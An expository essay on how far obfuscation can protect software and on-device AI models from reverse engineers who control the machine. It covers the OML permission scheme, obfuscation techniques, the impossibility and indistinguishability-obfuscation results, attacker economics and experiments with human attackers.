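# The limits of obfuscation against dedicated reverse engineers

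## The claim and the terms it needs

Obfuscation means rewriting a program, or an AI model, so that it computes the same results but is harder to understand, copy or change. Software companies use it to hide algorithms, cryptographic keys and licence checks in the products they ship to customers. Malware writers use it to keep analysts and antivirus tools from seeing what their code does. Deobfuscation means recovering a simpler, readable equivalent of the obfuscated program or model. A reverse engineer figures out how a program works from the shipped product, without its source code (the text the programmers wrote).

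Specialists usually judge that obfuscation deters casual attackers and slows skilled ones, but that a dedicated team will eventually get through. A November 2024 paper applied this judgement to AI models. It proposed OML ("open, monetizable and loyal"), a format for models that anyone can download and run locally, but that give good answers only with the owner's permission for each input. The paper considered obfuscation as one way to enforce that permission, but conceded that a dedicated team of reverse engineers would eventually break it, however advanced the method. It added that deobfuscation tools keep improving and that high-value models can attract many skilled people.

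A later revision of the proposal moves this passage to an appendix, unchanged. The revised main text is, if anything, blunter. It describes obfuscation as cheap and ready to use, but vulnerable to dedicated hackers and without any provable guarantee. It also rates obfuscation lowest of five constructions for robustness against someone who can inspect the model's internals.

The judgement is much older than the models. In *A Taxonomy of Obfuscating Transformations*, Collberg, Thomborson and Low (1997) wrote about Java programs, which companies had begun to distribute in a form that is easy to turn back into readable code. They began by conceding that a competent programmer with enough time, effort and determination can reverse engineer any application, but still recommended obfuscation as the most economical protection available. Y-Security's *Android Anti-Reversing Defenses*, a guide for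 people who test mobile apps, states that the reverse engineer "will therefore always win (given enough time and resources)".

### The host attacker

All these statements concern an attacker who owns the machine that runs the protected program, and who can read, pause and change everything on it. The research literature calls this person the man-at-the-end attacker; "host attacker" is a plainer name. *Evaluation Methodologies in Software Protection Research* (Kochberger, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2023) lists the host attacker's tools, including debuggers, which halt a program at any chosen step; disassemblers, which turn machine code into readable instructions; emulators; and custom operating systems. The security firm Quarkslab describes the same attacker for phone apps in *Practical Android Software Protection in the Wild*, where the attacker has the compiled app, a device under full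 control, every standard analysis tool and unlimited time. If the definition of the attacker includes unlimited time, it already partly assumes that the attacker eventually wins.

Encryption works against an eavesdropper on a network because the eavesdropper never holds the key. It doesn't give the same protection against the owner of the machine that runs the program. An ordinary processor cannot execute encrypted instructions, so the program has to obtain its key and decrypt itself into memory before it runs. The owner can then pause the machine and copy the memory. Collberg and colleagues concluded that encryption protects code only where hardware both decrypts and executes it. Trusted execution environments, parts of a processor designed to keep code and data hidden from the machine's owner, take this approach.

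Fully homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on data without decrypting it, avoids the problem mathematically. OML's designers put the slowdown from this encryption at 1,000 to 100,000 times on current workloads, which makes it impractical for a large language model. The owner can also keep the program on a server and sell only its output. Collberg and colleagues rated this the most secure choice because the attacker never receives the program. Obfuscation is for owners who want or need to ship ordinary software that runs on ordinary machines.

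The OML paper illustrates the difficulty with a check placed in front of a model. To run the model on an input *x*, a user sends the owner a scrambled version, *h(x)*. The owner signs this with a secret key and returns the signature, σ(*h(x)*), which serves as permission for that one input. The user's copy of the model verifies the signature with a public key and continues only if it is valid. Forging a signature without the secret key is infeasible, but an attacker doesn't need one, because the check is readable code in front of an ordinary model and the attacker can delete it.

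An owner therefore needs it to be hard to produce permissions without the key and hard to recover the plain model from the protected one. Signatures meet the first requirement. To meet the second, obfuscation has to entangle the permission check with the model so thoroughly that an attacker can't cleanly separate them. In the designers' construction, the result of the check enters the network's arithmetic at several points, for instance as a factor applied to a layer's output, so a missing permission produces a useless answer instead of an error message. The obfuscation tool then shuffles blocks of the program, scatters dead code among them and disguises constants. The permission scheme is only as strong as this entanglement, because an attacker who finds and neutralises the check can run the model without permission.

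### Four families of obfuscation

Layout obfuscation removes information that only human readers use. A variable called `days_left_in_trial` becomes `a`, and the comments disappear. The program runs as fast as before, and nobody can restore the old names from the file, because it no longer contains them.

Control-flow obfuscation disguises the order in which a program's steps run. A standard technique is the opaque predicate, a condition whose outcome is known when it is inserted but which a reader has to work out. In one example, Collberg and colleagues test whether *j*²(*j*+1)² is divisible by 4. It always is, because one of any two consecutive whole numbers is even, so *j*(*j*+1) is even and its square is a multiple of 4. The obfuscation tool can put this test in front of any statement, with the real code on the "yes" branch and plausible but wrong code on a "no" branch that never runs.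 Another technique, flattening, cuts a function into small blocks and returns to a central dispatcher after each one, so that a listing no longer shows which block follows which.

Data obfuscation hides the values a program uses. For example, a program might store a server's address only in encrypted form and decrypt it just before connecting.

Virtualization is the most drastic of the four. The tool invents a private instruction set, translates part of the program into it and ships an interpreter alongside. The number 17 might mean "add" in one product and something else in the next. A standard disassembler shows the interpreter and a table of numbers, and the reader has to learn the private instruction set before the translated code makes sense. Collberg and colleagues, who call this table interpretation, put the slowdown at roughly tenfold for each layer. They therefore advised keeping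 it for code that takes little of the running time or needs very high protection.

Reverse engineers can study a program in two ways. Static analysis means examining the program without running it. It covers all the code, including parts that rarely run, and the program can't react to being analyzed. Dynamic analysis means running the program and recording what it does. It reaches only the code that the chosen inputs trigger, but it records that code and its actual values after the program has decrypted them. But a running program can check for a debugger and stop working if it finds one.

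A given obfuscation seldom resists both methods equally well. The encrypted server address can't be understood by reading the file, but an attacker can run the program and pause it just after it decodes the address. The opaque predicate is easier to defeat by reading. A recording may show that the condition came out true a thousand times, which strongly suggests that it is always true, but the short argument about even numbers proves it without running anything. Attackers switch between the two methods as needed. Against OML's permission check, someone who had bought one valid permission could run the model once with it and once with a corrupted copy, then compare the recordings to see which computations differ and therefore depend on the permission.

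An AI model generally consists of a computational graph and weights. The graph is a list of operations (such as multiplying by a matrix, adding a vector or setting negative values to zero) and the connections between them. The weights are the numbers learned in training. They fill the matrices and account for nearly all of the model's size and most of its value. An on-device model is stored and run on the user's own phone, computer or appliance, so the host attacker has access to both the graph and the weights.

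Obfuscation tools for models use techniques from program obfuscation. They rename operations, wrap the weights in code, and insert extra layers and connections that leave the output unchanged. Much of this disguises the model's graph, which matters a good deal to someone who wants to learn how the designers built the model, and perhaps less to someone who only wants the weights.

### What counts as a break

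A break means that the attacker achieves their goal, which may be to extract a secret, obtain a working copy, or remove or bypass a check. Requiring recovery of the original source code would be too strict, since the rival developer in Collberg and colleagues' scenario needs only a version that he and his programmers can understand. A change that nobody can undo may therefore still fail as a protection. For example, the lost variable names can't be recovered, but a reverse engineer can read a function, see that it counts the days of a trial period, and rename it.

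The same protection can stop one attacker and fail against another because their goals differ. In the experiments in Quarkslab's *Defeating AI Assisted Reverse Engineering or at Least Trying To*, an AI agent received programs with hidden text strings, flattened control flow and opaque predicates. One routine decrypted its data with AES-256, a standard cipher that nobody knows how to break by guessing keys, and derived a separate key for each entry. The agent found the encrypted data and the decoding routines, copied the relevant code into Python and ran it to print the strings, so it didn't have to break the cipher. Where the code looked too hard to extract, it ran the program in an emulator or on the target device. This completely defeats the protection for an attacker who wants the strings, but a competitor who wanted to understand the whole algorithm would still have to untangle the flattened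 control flow.

Some breaks never touch the obfuscated code at all. A bypass leaves that code intact and defeats the protection from outside it. OML's designers analyse a bypass in which an attacker pays for *N* answers from the protected model and trains a substitute on them. Suppose that the attacker's family of candidate models includes one that matches the original exactly. Then a number of answers on the order of

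(*d* + log(1/δ)) / ε²

is enough to bring the substitute's average error down to ε with probability 1 − δ, where *d* measures how flexible the family of candidates is. For a large network *d* is enormous, so the formula asks for a very large number of paid answers, and it leaves out the computing work of training altogether. It is a weak threat to the biggest models. Still, better obfuscation would not change any term in it. The designers' own remedy is to limit how many answers the owner authorises.

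### Three claims in one slogan

"It is a question of when, not whether" combines three claims. The no-guarantee claim is that no obfuscation in practical use is guaranteed to hold. The eventual-break claim is that every obfuscation in use will be broken. The early-break claim is that each will be broken soon enough to matter to its owner. The early-break claim implies the eventual-break claim, which implies the no-guarantee claim, but neither implication holds in reverse.

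The three claims can be stated using two quantities. A protection's survival time, *T*, is the time from its release to its first known break, and *L* is the period during which its owner needs it. Under the no-guarantee claim, nobody can show in advance that *T* will exceed *L*. Under the eventual-break claim, *T* is finite for every protection. Under the early-break claim, *T* is smaller than *L*. Suppose a protection has a steady break rate of 5 per cent a year, where the break rate is the chance per unit of time that any attacker breaks a protection not yet broken. It is certain to be broken eventually, but it has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting two years, so an owner who needs only two years has little reason to care about the eventual break.

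Practitioners hardly dispute the modest claim that obfuscation does not guarantee protection. Heffner and Collberg start from it in *The Obfuscation Executive*. They write that obfuscation is generally not expected to give complete, long-term protection, and that it only trades some of the program's speed for an increase in the resources an attacker needs.

Kochberger and colleagues state the eventual-break claim outright, writing that attackers always succeed given enough resources and time. They limit this claim to current practical protections and set aside mathematically founded obfuscation as not ready for general use. Even with that limit, the claim has two weaknesses. The phrase "enough time" allows any counterexample to be dismissed, because if a protection survives for ten years, one can reply that the attackers needed eleven. Attackers also don't always do what they are able to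 do. An app that interests nobody may never be broken, even if a competent engineer could break it in a week.

There is also less measured evidence than the word "always" suggests. Kochberger and colleagues examined 572 papers on obfuscation and on the analysis of protected code. They report that the field has no generally accepted way to measure a protection's strength, and only 20 of the papers present experiments in which people performed tasks. The claim that protections are eventually broken rests mainly on practitioners' experience and on the logic of the host attacker's position. Both give the claim some support, but neither shows how long a protection will last.

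An owner deciding whether to obfuscate a model needs to know whether the protection will be broken early. OML does not claim that it will, since it says "when" without giving a date. Kochberger and colleagues describe the aim of legitimate protection as making an attack unprofitable, partly by delaying it. Malware authors make the same calculation, since they need their code to stay obscure only until it has earned enough money or done enough damage.

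To turn the slogan into a warning against obfuscating valuable models, one has to accept several premises, and any of them could fail while the others stand:

- Mathematics offers no practical way to hide a program from the person who runs it.
- The extra cost that obfuscation imposes is one that a dedicated attacker (a host attacker with skill, time and a reason to continue after the first failures) can and will pay.
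- Real protections have fallen within the period in which their owners needed them.
- The tools for deobfuscation, which now include language models, improve faster than the obfuscation does.
- Neural networks are no easier to hide than ordinary programs.
- Valuable models do attract skilled reverse engineers, and those people choose to attack the obfuscation when there may be cheaper ways to get the model.

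## What theory proves about hiding a program

Cryptographers treat obfuscation much as they treat encryption. They define what an attacker should be unable to do, then try to prove that some construction prevents it, usually assuming that a particular mathematical problem is hard. No obfuscator can meet the most natural definition for every program. A weaker definition can be met, but it takes too much computation for everyday use.

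### The virtual black box

Suppose a company keeps a program on its own server, where customers send inputs and receive outputs. The customers learn only what the outputs reveal. An ideal obfuscator would give the same protection to a program that the customers hold themselves. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2001) formally defined this ideal as a virtual black box and proved that no obfuscator can achieve it for every program.

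Under their definition, an obfuscator *O* turns a program *P* into a program *O(P)* that computes the same function. *O(P)* may be larger and slower, but only polynomially so: its size may grow with the square or cube of the original's, for example, but not exponentially. The security condition is that for every efficient attacker *A* there is an efficient simulator *S* such that

|Pr[*A*(*O(P)*) = 1] − Pr[*S*ᴾ = 1]| ≤ α(|*P*|)

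Here *A* reads the obfuscated code and outputs a single bit, such as a guess at the first bit of a hidden key. *S*ᴾ receives the size of *P* but can otherwise only send *P* inputs and read the outputs. The term α shrinks faster than one divided by any polynomial in the program's size, so for large programs the two probabilities are practically equal. Queries alone must therefore help someone guess the bit just as much as the code does.

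The condition covers only attacks that output one bit, which makes it as easy as possible to satisfy. A stricter version covering everything an attacker can compute from the code would fail, because the attacker can output the obfuscated program itself, and for most interesting functions nobody could produce a working copy from queries alone. Obfuscation therefore does nothing by itself to stop someone from copying the file.

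### Why no universal obfuscator exists

The proof uses two programs built around two secret random strings, *a* and *b*, each *k* bits long. One program, here called the lockbox, returns *b* on the input *a* and a string of zeros on every other input. The other, the tester, takes a program's code as input, runs it on *a*, and returns 1 if the result is *b* and 0 otherwise. The tester stops after a set number of steps, so a submitted program can't keep it running for ever.

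An attacker with obfuscated copies of the lockbox and the tester can feed the lockbox's code to the tester without understanding either program. The tester returns 1, because obfuscation preserves what programs do. If the lockbox were replaced with a dummy that always returns zeros, the tester would return 0, so a single run is enough to tell the two apart, except in the one case out of 2ᵏ where *b* is all zeros.

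An attacker who can only send queries gets zeros from the lockbox unless one of the queries is *a*. The tester accepts any program, but the attacker has no lockbox code to submit, and a program written without knowledge of the secrets has a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of mapping *a* to *b*. If *k* is 128, a trillion queries succeed with a probability of about 3 in 10²⁷. So an attacker can determine something from the code that queries do not reveal, which violates the definition. Obfuscated code, however tangled, is still a short and complete description of a function, and another program can take it as input.

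The argument so far uses two programs. Barak and colleagues combine them into one by adding a selector bit to the input. When the bit is 0, the merged program acts as the lockbox, and when it is 1, as the tester. The attacker makes two copies of the obfuscated program, fixes the selector at 0 in one and at 1 in the other, and feeds the lockbox copy to the tester copy. Someone who can only query the merged program learns no more than someone who can query the two separate programs, so the same argument applies.

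The proof is harder for circuits, which are fixed networks of logic gates, because a circuit accepts inputs of only one length and the obfuscated lockbox may be too long to fit into the tester. The proof therefore replaces the tester with three services that share a secret encryption key. The first gives out the encrypted bits of *a*. The second takes two encrypted bits and a logic operation, and returns the encrypted result. The third takes a list of encrypted bits and reveals *a* if they decrypt to *b*. An attacker who holds the lockbox circuit can work through it gate by gate on encrypted values and submit the result, so the whole circuit never has to fit into one input. Someone without the circuit has only the encrypted bits and doesn't know what computation to perform on them. This version of the proof assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute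 and hard to invert. But an efficient virtual black-box obfuscator would provide a one-way function, so the impossibility result doesn't depend on any unproved assumption.

The result also holds if the obfuscator has unlimited computing time or the obfuscated program makes rare mistakes. Barak and colleagues construct programs whose entire source code anyone can recover from any other program that computes the same function, although queries reveal practically nothing about that code. They extend the result to encryption schemes, so no general method can turn every secure cipher into white-box cryptography (cipher code written to hide its key from someone who holds and runs it). Under common assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring, the result holds even for threshold circuits with a fixed number of layers. A threshold gate adds up weighted inputs and switches on when the sum passes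 a limit, as the simplest artificial neuron does, so writing a program as a neural network doesn't exempt it from the theorem.

But the theorem proves only that some programs can't be hidden. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and an ordinary app has no built-in tester that accepts code and checks it against the app's own secrets. They conclude that the virtual black box is the wrong goal for a general-purpose obfuscator, but leave open whether programs can be made unintelligible in some other precise sense.

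### Password checks can be hidden

A point function, such as a password check, returns 1 on one secret input *a* and 0 on all others. If the program stores *a* in its code, any reader can find it. A better program stores only *h(a)*, where *h* is a hash function, a public function that is hard to reverse. To check a guess *x*, the program computes *h(x)* and compares it with the stored value.

This is provably a virtual black box if the hash function behaves like a random oracle, an idealised public function whose outputs are completely random. The stored value then only lets the attacker test guesses, which they can already do by querying the program. Real hash functions are not random oracles, and proofs without this idealisation need stronger assumptions than most cryptography does, such as the existence of a one-way function that no efficient attacker can invert much better than by guessing.

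How much this protects *a* depends on how hard *a* is to guess. If *a* is a six-digit PIN, an attacker can find it within a million tries. The proof still holds, because an attacker could find the PIN just as quickly by querying a real black box with no limit on queries.

On its own, the lockbox from the impossibility proof can also be hidden in this way. The program stores *h(a)* and a copy of *b* scrambled by a second hash of *a*, so only someone who enters *a* can unscramble it. The impossibility comes from combining the lockbox with a tester that examines any code it receives.

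Point functions are of limited use to a software company. A host attacker who wants to get past a licence check can delete the check without learning the password. Deletion fails if *b* is a key that decrypts the rest of the program, but then every paying customer receives *a*, and any of them can unlock the program and pass on the decrypted copy. The technique can't stop these customers, who are usually the people a company worries about, because it only hides the secret from people who were never given it.

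### Indistinguishability obfuscation

Barak and colleagues proposed a weaker goal that their theorem doesn't rule out, now called indistinguishability obfuscation, or iO. As Hsieh et al. (2025) state it, iO requires that if two circuits have the same size and produce the same output on every input, no efficient attacker can tell their obfuscated versions apart.

For example, one program might add the numbers from 1 to *n* one at a time, while another computes *n*(*n*+1)/2. After padding to equal length and obfuscation with iO, nobody could tell which method the programmer had used. The difficulty is in doing this efficiently. With unlimited time, the obfuscator could simply search through all circuits in a fixed order and output the first that computes the right function, which would be the same circuit for both programs.

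In 2007 Shafi Goldwasser and Guy Rothblum showed that an efficient iO scheme is the best possible obfuscator, even though the definition of iO concerns only programs that already do the same thing. This means that iO hides whatever any other obfuscator can hide. Suppose that another obfuscator, *O*, hides a secret in a program *P*. Apply iO to *O(P)*, and separately to *P* padded to the same size. Both programs compute the same function, so the two results are indistinguishable, and an attack that extracts the secret from one would also work on the other. If such an attack existed, anyone who holds *O(P)* could apply iO to it and extract the secret, which contradicts the assumption that *O* hides it.

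This is a relative guarantee, and it may not protect a given secret. iO can't protect programs whose source code can be recovered from any equivalent program. It also doesn't guarantee that obfuscated copies of a cipher with different keys are indistinguishable, because the copies compute different functions. To prove that iO hides the key, a designer has to show that some equivalent program exists from which the key is hard to extract. In a neural network, reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, leaves the outputs unchanged. iO would hide the original order, but an owner is unlikely to care about that. Whether it would hide anything more valuable depends on what the function itself reveals.

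Finding an efficient construction took nearly two decades. A candidate from 2013 relied on an assumption that later proved false. In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai (a co-author of the impossibility proof) built iO from four assumptions that cryptographers had already studied and widely believed. One concerns elliptic-curve groups, two concern linear equations with random errors, and one concerns pseudorandom generators in which each output bit depends on only a few input bits. *Lattice-based Obfuscation from NTRU and Equivocal LWE* (Cini, Lai and Woo, 2025) notes that the construction is not secure against quantum computers, and much of the newer research looks for one that would be.

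### What iO costs to run

The security writer Schneier (2020), in *Indistinguishability Obfuscation*, called the 2020 construction an amazing theoretical result but "not even remotely close to being practical", with simple calculations taking days. A 2017 implementation of an older candidate needed 23.5 minutes and 11.6 gigabytes to obfuscate a function that checks whether 32 bits are all 1. An estimate for obfuscating the AES cipher with an older candidate was 18 petabytes (18 million gigabytes), with each evaluation taking about 272 years.

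More recent figures come from Machina iO, a research team at the Ethereum Foundation. Obfuscating a 4-bit circuit can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file, according to *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, a Zero Knowledge podcast newsletter based on an interview with the team. A circuit with four input bits has only 16 possible inputs, so anyone could learn what it does by trying them all.

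A complete implementation would probably require more resources. In the July 2025 *Talk about Diamond iO at the Obfuscation workshop*, Suegami (2025) listed the gaps in the team's code, which is probably the code behind the newsletter's figures. The code encrypted a fixed key instead of the whole circuit and left out the hashing step that turns the team's intermediate scheme into full iO. Suegami also warned that the chosen parameters might be less secure than assumed.

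The design behind this code removes one large bottleneck. Many iO schemes start from functional encryption, in which a special key turns an encrypted input into the output of one particular circuit and reveals nothing else. To build iO from this, earlier schemes had to rerun the encryption procedure inside the computation for every input bit. Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025), in *Diamond iO*, replace those runs with matrix multiplications. They estimate that this makes the step at least 2¹¹⁸ times faster and that it now takes less than 10⁻³¹ per cent of the total evaluation time.

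That percentage also implies that if the improved step took one nanosecond, the whole evaluation would need more than 10²⁴ seconds of computation, around two million times the age of the universe. Suegami and colleagues still described iO as "far from practical" when they revised the paper in June 2026.

The team's next target is circuits with at least 64 input bits. Its roadmap for 2026, PSE's *Machina iO*, sets that target for the third quarter and lists the work as 10 per cent complete, with a first-quarter task still in progress. Going from four input bits to a usable language model would require a vast increase in both input length and circuit size. A prompt of 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) is roughly 16,000 input bits. A language model with 7 billion weights, small by current standards, takes up 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. Producing each new token takes around 7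 billion multiplications, and each multiplication takes hundreds of logic gates.

An owner might not need to obfuscate the whole network. Suegami and Bottazzi (2025), in *Scalable Private World Computer via Root iO*, propose obfuscating one fixed circuit, once, and running the main computation under fully homomorphic encryption. Their design is for blockchain programs, but it could in principle serve an AI model. The user's machine would compute on encrypted weights, and the small obfuscated circuit would hold the decryption key. The circuit would release an answer only after checking a short proof that the machine had run the right computation. The work needed for obfuscation would then no longer grow with the size of the network. But the encrypted computation would still be too slow for a large language model, and Suegami and Bottazzi list components that still lack practical implementations,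 including the proof check inside the obfuscated circuit.

### What the outputs give away

Even if an owner could ship a perfect virtual black box with no overhead, a buyer could still train a substitute on its outputs. The definition allows this because it limits only what the code reveals beyond the outputs.

Functions differ greatly in how much their outputs reveal. Barak and colleagues point out that some can be learned exactly from queries, and that an obfuscator for these can publish whatever the learning procedure produces, since it reveals nothing an attacker couldn't learn from queries. Pseudorandom functions are the opposite extreme, since an attacker who has seen any feasible number of outputs still can't predict the next one. A trained neural network presumably falls between the two. Its owner trained it on examples, which suggests that someone else could train a similar one,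 though perhaps only with far more examples than an attacker can collect.

*OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) proves three results about how well any scheme can protect a model that requires permission for each input. The most general result is that no scheme is perfectly secure against an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited authorised answers, because that attacker can reconstruct the model's behaviour from the answers alone.

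Another result shows that if iO exists for the relevant class of models, and nobody can forge permissions, then a scheme exists that resists both extraction of the model and forgery of permissions. This is about the strongest support theory offers for hiding a model in software. The definition of iO doesn't supply extraction resistance by itself, so the proof also depends on the permission check. Without that check, an attacker could evaluate the obfuscated model freely. The result shows only that such a scheme exists and doesn't reduce iO's computational overhead.

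The remaining result is the estimate, already described, of how many paid answers are enough to train a substitute. Besides an exact match among the attacker's candidate models, it requires inputs drawn independently at random from the distribution on which the substitute will be judged, and an attacker who finds the candidate that fits the answers best. Cheng and colleagues conclude that an owner who wants to prevent this must authorise fewer than

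*c*(*d* + log(1/δ)) / ε²

answers, where *d* is again the flexibility of the candidate models, ε the tolerated average squared error, δ the chance that the substitute misses it, and *c* a constant that they leave unspecified.

The number of answers an attacker needs depends heavily on the size of the model. A rough estimate can take *c* as 1, ignore the small logarithmic term, allow an error of 0.1, and let *d* equal the number of weights, which is crude and may be too low for deep networks. On these assumptions, an attacker could copy a recogniser of spoken commands with 100,000 weights from about 10 million answers, which a phone producing 100 answers a second would generate in 28 hours. A model with 7 billion weights would require 700 billion answers, which would take more than 200 years at the same speed.

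The formula gives a number of answers that is enough for an attacker under the stated conditions, so an owner shouldn't treat it as a safe limit. Fewer may be enough if the attacker chooses especially informative inputs, starts from a model that already has most of the required skills, or copies only the one skill they want. Only an owner who controls permissions can enforce any limit, since users of an ordinary on-device model can run as many queries as they like.

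### Unproven is not the same as broken

Commercial obfuscators use techniques such as flattening, opaque predicates and virtualization rather than indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), and no comparable security proof exists for these techniques. Cheng and colleagues describe the core assumption of such obfuscation as "security by obscurity". This supports the claims that commercial obfuscation offers no guarantee and that, for now, mathematics offers no practical way to hide a program from the person who runs it. For most programs, the obstacle is that iO takes too much computation. No theorem rules out an iO scheme fast enough to use, and such a scheme would protect at least some secrets that commercial tools can't.

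Theory gives much less support to the claim that obfuscation will eventually be broken. The attack of Barak and colleagues works because the program contains a tester that accepts its own code, so it gives a reverse engineer no way to find the key in a banking app or remove the permission check from a model. The lack of a security proof doesn't show that obfuscation will be broken either, since nobody has proved that AES is secure. Cryptographers trust AES because experts have attacked the published design for decades without finding a practical way to break it. Commercial obfuscation has to meet the same test, so the argument that it will be broken depends on what attackers have done to real products.

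## What it means to raise the attacker's cost

Commercial obfuscators have no security proof, so people usually defend them by arguing that an attacker will need more time and money than the prize is worth. To check this, the software's owner would want to know how many hours of skilled work a given obfuscation adds. Researchers have proposed ways to measure obfuscation since the 1990s, but none of these methods gives that number.

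### Potency, resilience, stealth and cost

Collberg and colleagues rated obfuscations by potency, resilience and cost, and added stealth a year later. Potency is the degree to which an obfuscation confuses a human reader. They define it as

potency = *E*(*P′*) / *E*(*P*) − 1

where *P* is the original program, *P′* the obfuscated one, and *E* a measure of complexity borrowed from software engineering, such as the program's length, the number of conditions in it or the depth to which its loops are nested. If an obfuscation doubles the number of conditions, its potency on that measure is 1. They deliberately left open which measure to use, and in practice they graded potency as low, medium or high.

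A programmer can easily inflate potency by putting the test `if (5 == 2)` in front of a block of junk. This makes the program longer and adds a condition, but a simple tool will detect that the junk never runs and delete it. Resilience describes how well an obfuscation holds up against an automatic deobfuscator. It combines the work of writing the deobfuscator with the time and memory needed to run it. Collberg and colleagues estimate the work from how much of the program the obfuscation affects, which ranges from a single block to several processes running at once. They estimate the time and memory from whether the deobfuscator's running time grows polynomially or exponentially. The result is again a grade, from "trivial" to "full", with "one-way" reserved for changes that no tool can reverse, such as deleting variable names.

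Stealth is the degree to which obfuscated code blends in with the code around it. It depends on the program, since dense arithmetic stands out in a calendar app but not in a video decoder. De Sutter (2025), in *A New Framework of Software Obfuscation Evaluation Criteria*, points out that code that blends in can still be easy to find. If an obfuscator inserts the same sequence of instructions every time, a simple pattern search will soon find every copy, even if the sequence also occurs in ordinary code.

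In this scheme, cost means the owner's cost, which is the extra time and memory that the protected program uses. It is the only one of the four that anyone can measure directly, and the one that researchers measure most. Kochberger and colleagues looked at 248 papers that implement an obfuscation for legitimate software. Of these, 79 per cent measured cost, 39 per cent potency and 16 per cent resilience, while 37 per cent reported no measurement of strength.

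These grades are hard to convert into hours partly because the complexity measures come from research on software maintenance. De Sutter, who co-wrote the survey by Kochberger and colleagues, argues that these measures are contested even for ordinary code and that using them on obfuscated code is more doubtful.

Another obstacle is that attackers can choose their method. De Sutter gives an example with two analyses that reveal the same secret. On the original program, the first takes 10 seconds and the second takes 2. After obfuscation, the first takes 5 seconds and the second takes 8. An attacker who knows which analysis is faster now needs 5 seconds instead of 2, while one who runs both needs 13 instead of 12. Under a definition Nagra and Collberg proposed in 2009, this obfuscation isn't potent at all, because it makes one of the analyses easier. The effort an attack requires is that of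 the easiest method the attacker can find, which depends on what the attacker knows as well as on the program.

De Sutter's framework separately assesses an obfuscation's effect on standard attacks, its effect on attacks designed specifically against it, and the work of preparing those specific attacks. This comes closer to measuring the attacker's cost, but De Sutter prescribes no common scale and expects researchers to judge several of the criteria only qualitatively.

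Cheng and colleagues define a scheme as resistant to model extraction if no attacker who runs for time *t* and obtains *N* authorised answers succeeds with a probability above ε. A model owner would want this guarantee, but without a security proof, nobody can confidently give a value of *t* for a commercial obfuscator.

### When an attack pays

Even without exact hours, the economic argument has a clear form. An attack is worth attempting when

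*p* × *V* > *C*

where *V* is the value of success to the attacker, *p* the chance of success and *C* the cost of the attempt in working time, tools and legal risk.

Suppose that an attempt on a protected program takes an expert 2,000 hours, about a year's work, at $100 an hour, and succeeds half the time. (The prices and break rates here and in later examples are illustrative, not measured.) The attempt costs $200,000, so it pays only if success is worth more than $400,000. A customer who wants to avoid a $60 licence fee would not try, but a rival company that could save $1 million in development would. In this sense, obfuscation deters casual attackers but not the few who have the most to gain.

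An owner can also raise *C* without making the code harder to read. Cheng and colleagues aim for an equilibrium in which rational users buy permissions because circumvention would be a worse deal. The version of their scheme that they built combines fingerprints, which help the owner recognise a misused model afterwards, with financial enforcement such as collateral. A 20 per cent chance of losing a $50,000 deposit adds $10,000 to the expected cost of an attack, however skilled the attacker is, but it adds nothing for someone who got the file from a friend and never paid a deposit.

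### One break, many users

Deterrence of this kind works only if each attacker has to pay the full cost. If the expert in the example succeeds and gives a working copy to 100,000 people, the $200,000 comes to $2 per user, and the customer with the $60 licence fee can afford it after all. In general, the cost per user is

*C* / *n* + *r*

where *n* is the number of users and *r* is the cost of applying the break to one more copy. When *n* is large, only *r* matters, and for an unprotected copy *r* is the effort of a download.

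Somebody has to spend the $200,000 first. The 100,000 users don't know each other and can't easily collect $2 each in advance, and an expert who publishes the copy gives up most of the chance to sell it. So the $2 figure doesn't show that anyone will try, but it does make the number of people deterred a poor guide to safety. A single attacker with an unusual motive, such as a reputation to build or a website that earns money from pirated software, can release a copy to everyone who was deterred. But a competitor who extracts an algorithm will probably keep it private, so other attackers would have to pay the full cost again.

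Attackers share tools as well as copies. De Sutter criticises the definition of resilience for leaving this out, since everyone can reuse a deobfuscator once its author has published it. In one set of experiments, the limits of existing tools mattered a great deal to professional attackers. The emulator QEMU couldn't correctly run programs that contained a defence against debuggers. Valgrind, a tool for recording what a program does, needed modification before it could handle recordings larger than 2 gigabytes, but anyone who obtains the modified version can skip that work.

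Owners can respond by obfuscating each customer's copy differently, so that a patch for one copy fails on another. Kochberger and colleagues describe this diversity as a way to prevent large-scale use of a single attack. Diversity raises *r* for attacks that each user must carry out on their own copy, such as removing a licence check with a patch. It does little to protect a secret that is the same in every copy. Once someone has extracted a model's plain weights, they run on any suitable machine, so nobody has to attack a second copy.

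### Experiments with human attackers

The most direct evidence about *p* and *C* comes from experiments in which people attack obfuscated code. *A family of experiments to assess the effectiveness and efficiency* (Ceccato, Di Penta and colleagues, 2013) reports five of these, with 74 students from four universities. The students worked with code decompiled from two small Java programs, a car-racing game and a chat client, each a little over 1,000 lines long. They had to complete four tasks for each program.

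Two tasks tested understanding, such as finding the code that counts completed laps. The other two were attacks. In the game, students had to stop the fuel from running down and let the car take a shortcut across the central island. In the chat client, they had to send messages to a room without entering it and put a false time on their messages. An attack counted as successful if the altered program passed a prepared test. Kochberger and colleagues list the experiments as four hours long.

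Two of the experiments, with 32 students in total, compared clear code with code whose names had been replaced with random ones. Another, with 16 students, compared clear code with code containing opaque predicates, which are disguised conditions whose outcome never changes. The remaining 26 students took part in a comparison of the two obfuscations. Renaming, the simpler technique, was better at keeping students from completing the attacks.

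The formula for potency would have predicted the opposite. Opaque predicates increased the game from 1,215 to 3,783 lines, which gives a potency of 2.1 if complexity is measured in lines. Renaming left the length unchanged, so its potency on that measure is zero. Collberg and colleagues recognised that names are very informative to a human reader, and they judged renaming far more potent than removing the code's formatting, but none of the complexity measures they listed accounts for names.

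The comparison may somewhat understate how much opaque predicates hinder an attacker. The available tools insert them in a way that makes decompilers fail, so the experimenters used a milder form that the students could read. A real attacker would first have had to work around the decompiler's failure.

The students also recorded when they started and finished each task, and Ceccato and colleagues analysed these times only for correct solutions. This is reasonable, because a failed attempt has no completion time, but it leaves out the time spent on failures. Suppose one person in ten breaks a program in an hour, while the other nine give up after three hours each. The average time to success is one hour, but the group has spent 28 hours on a single break. The number of successes divided by all the time spent is a better guide to the effort required.

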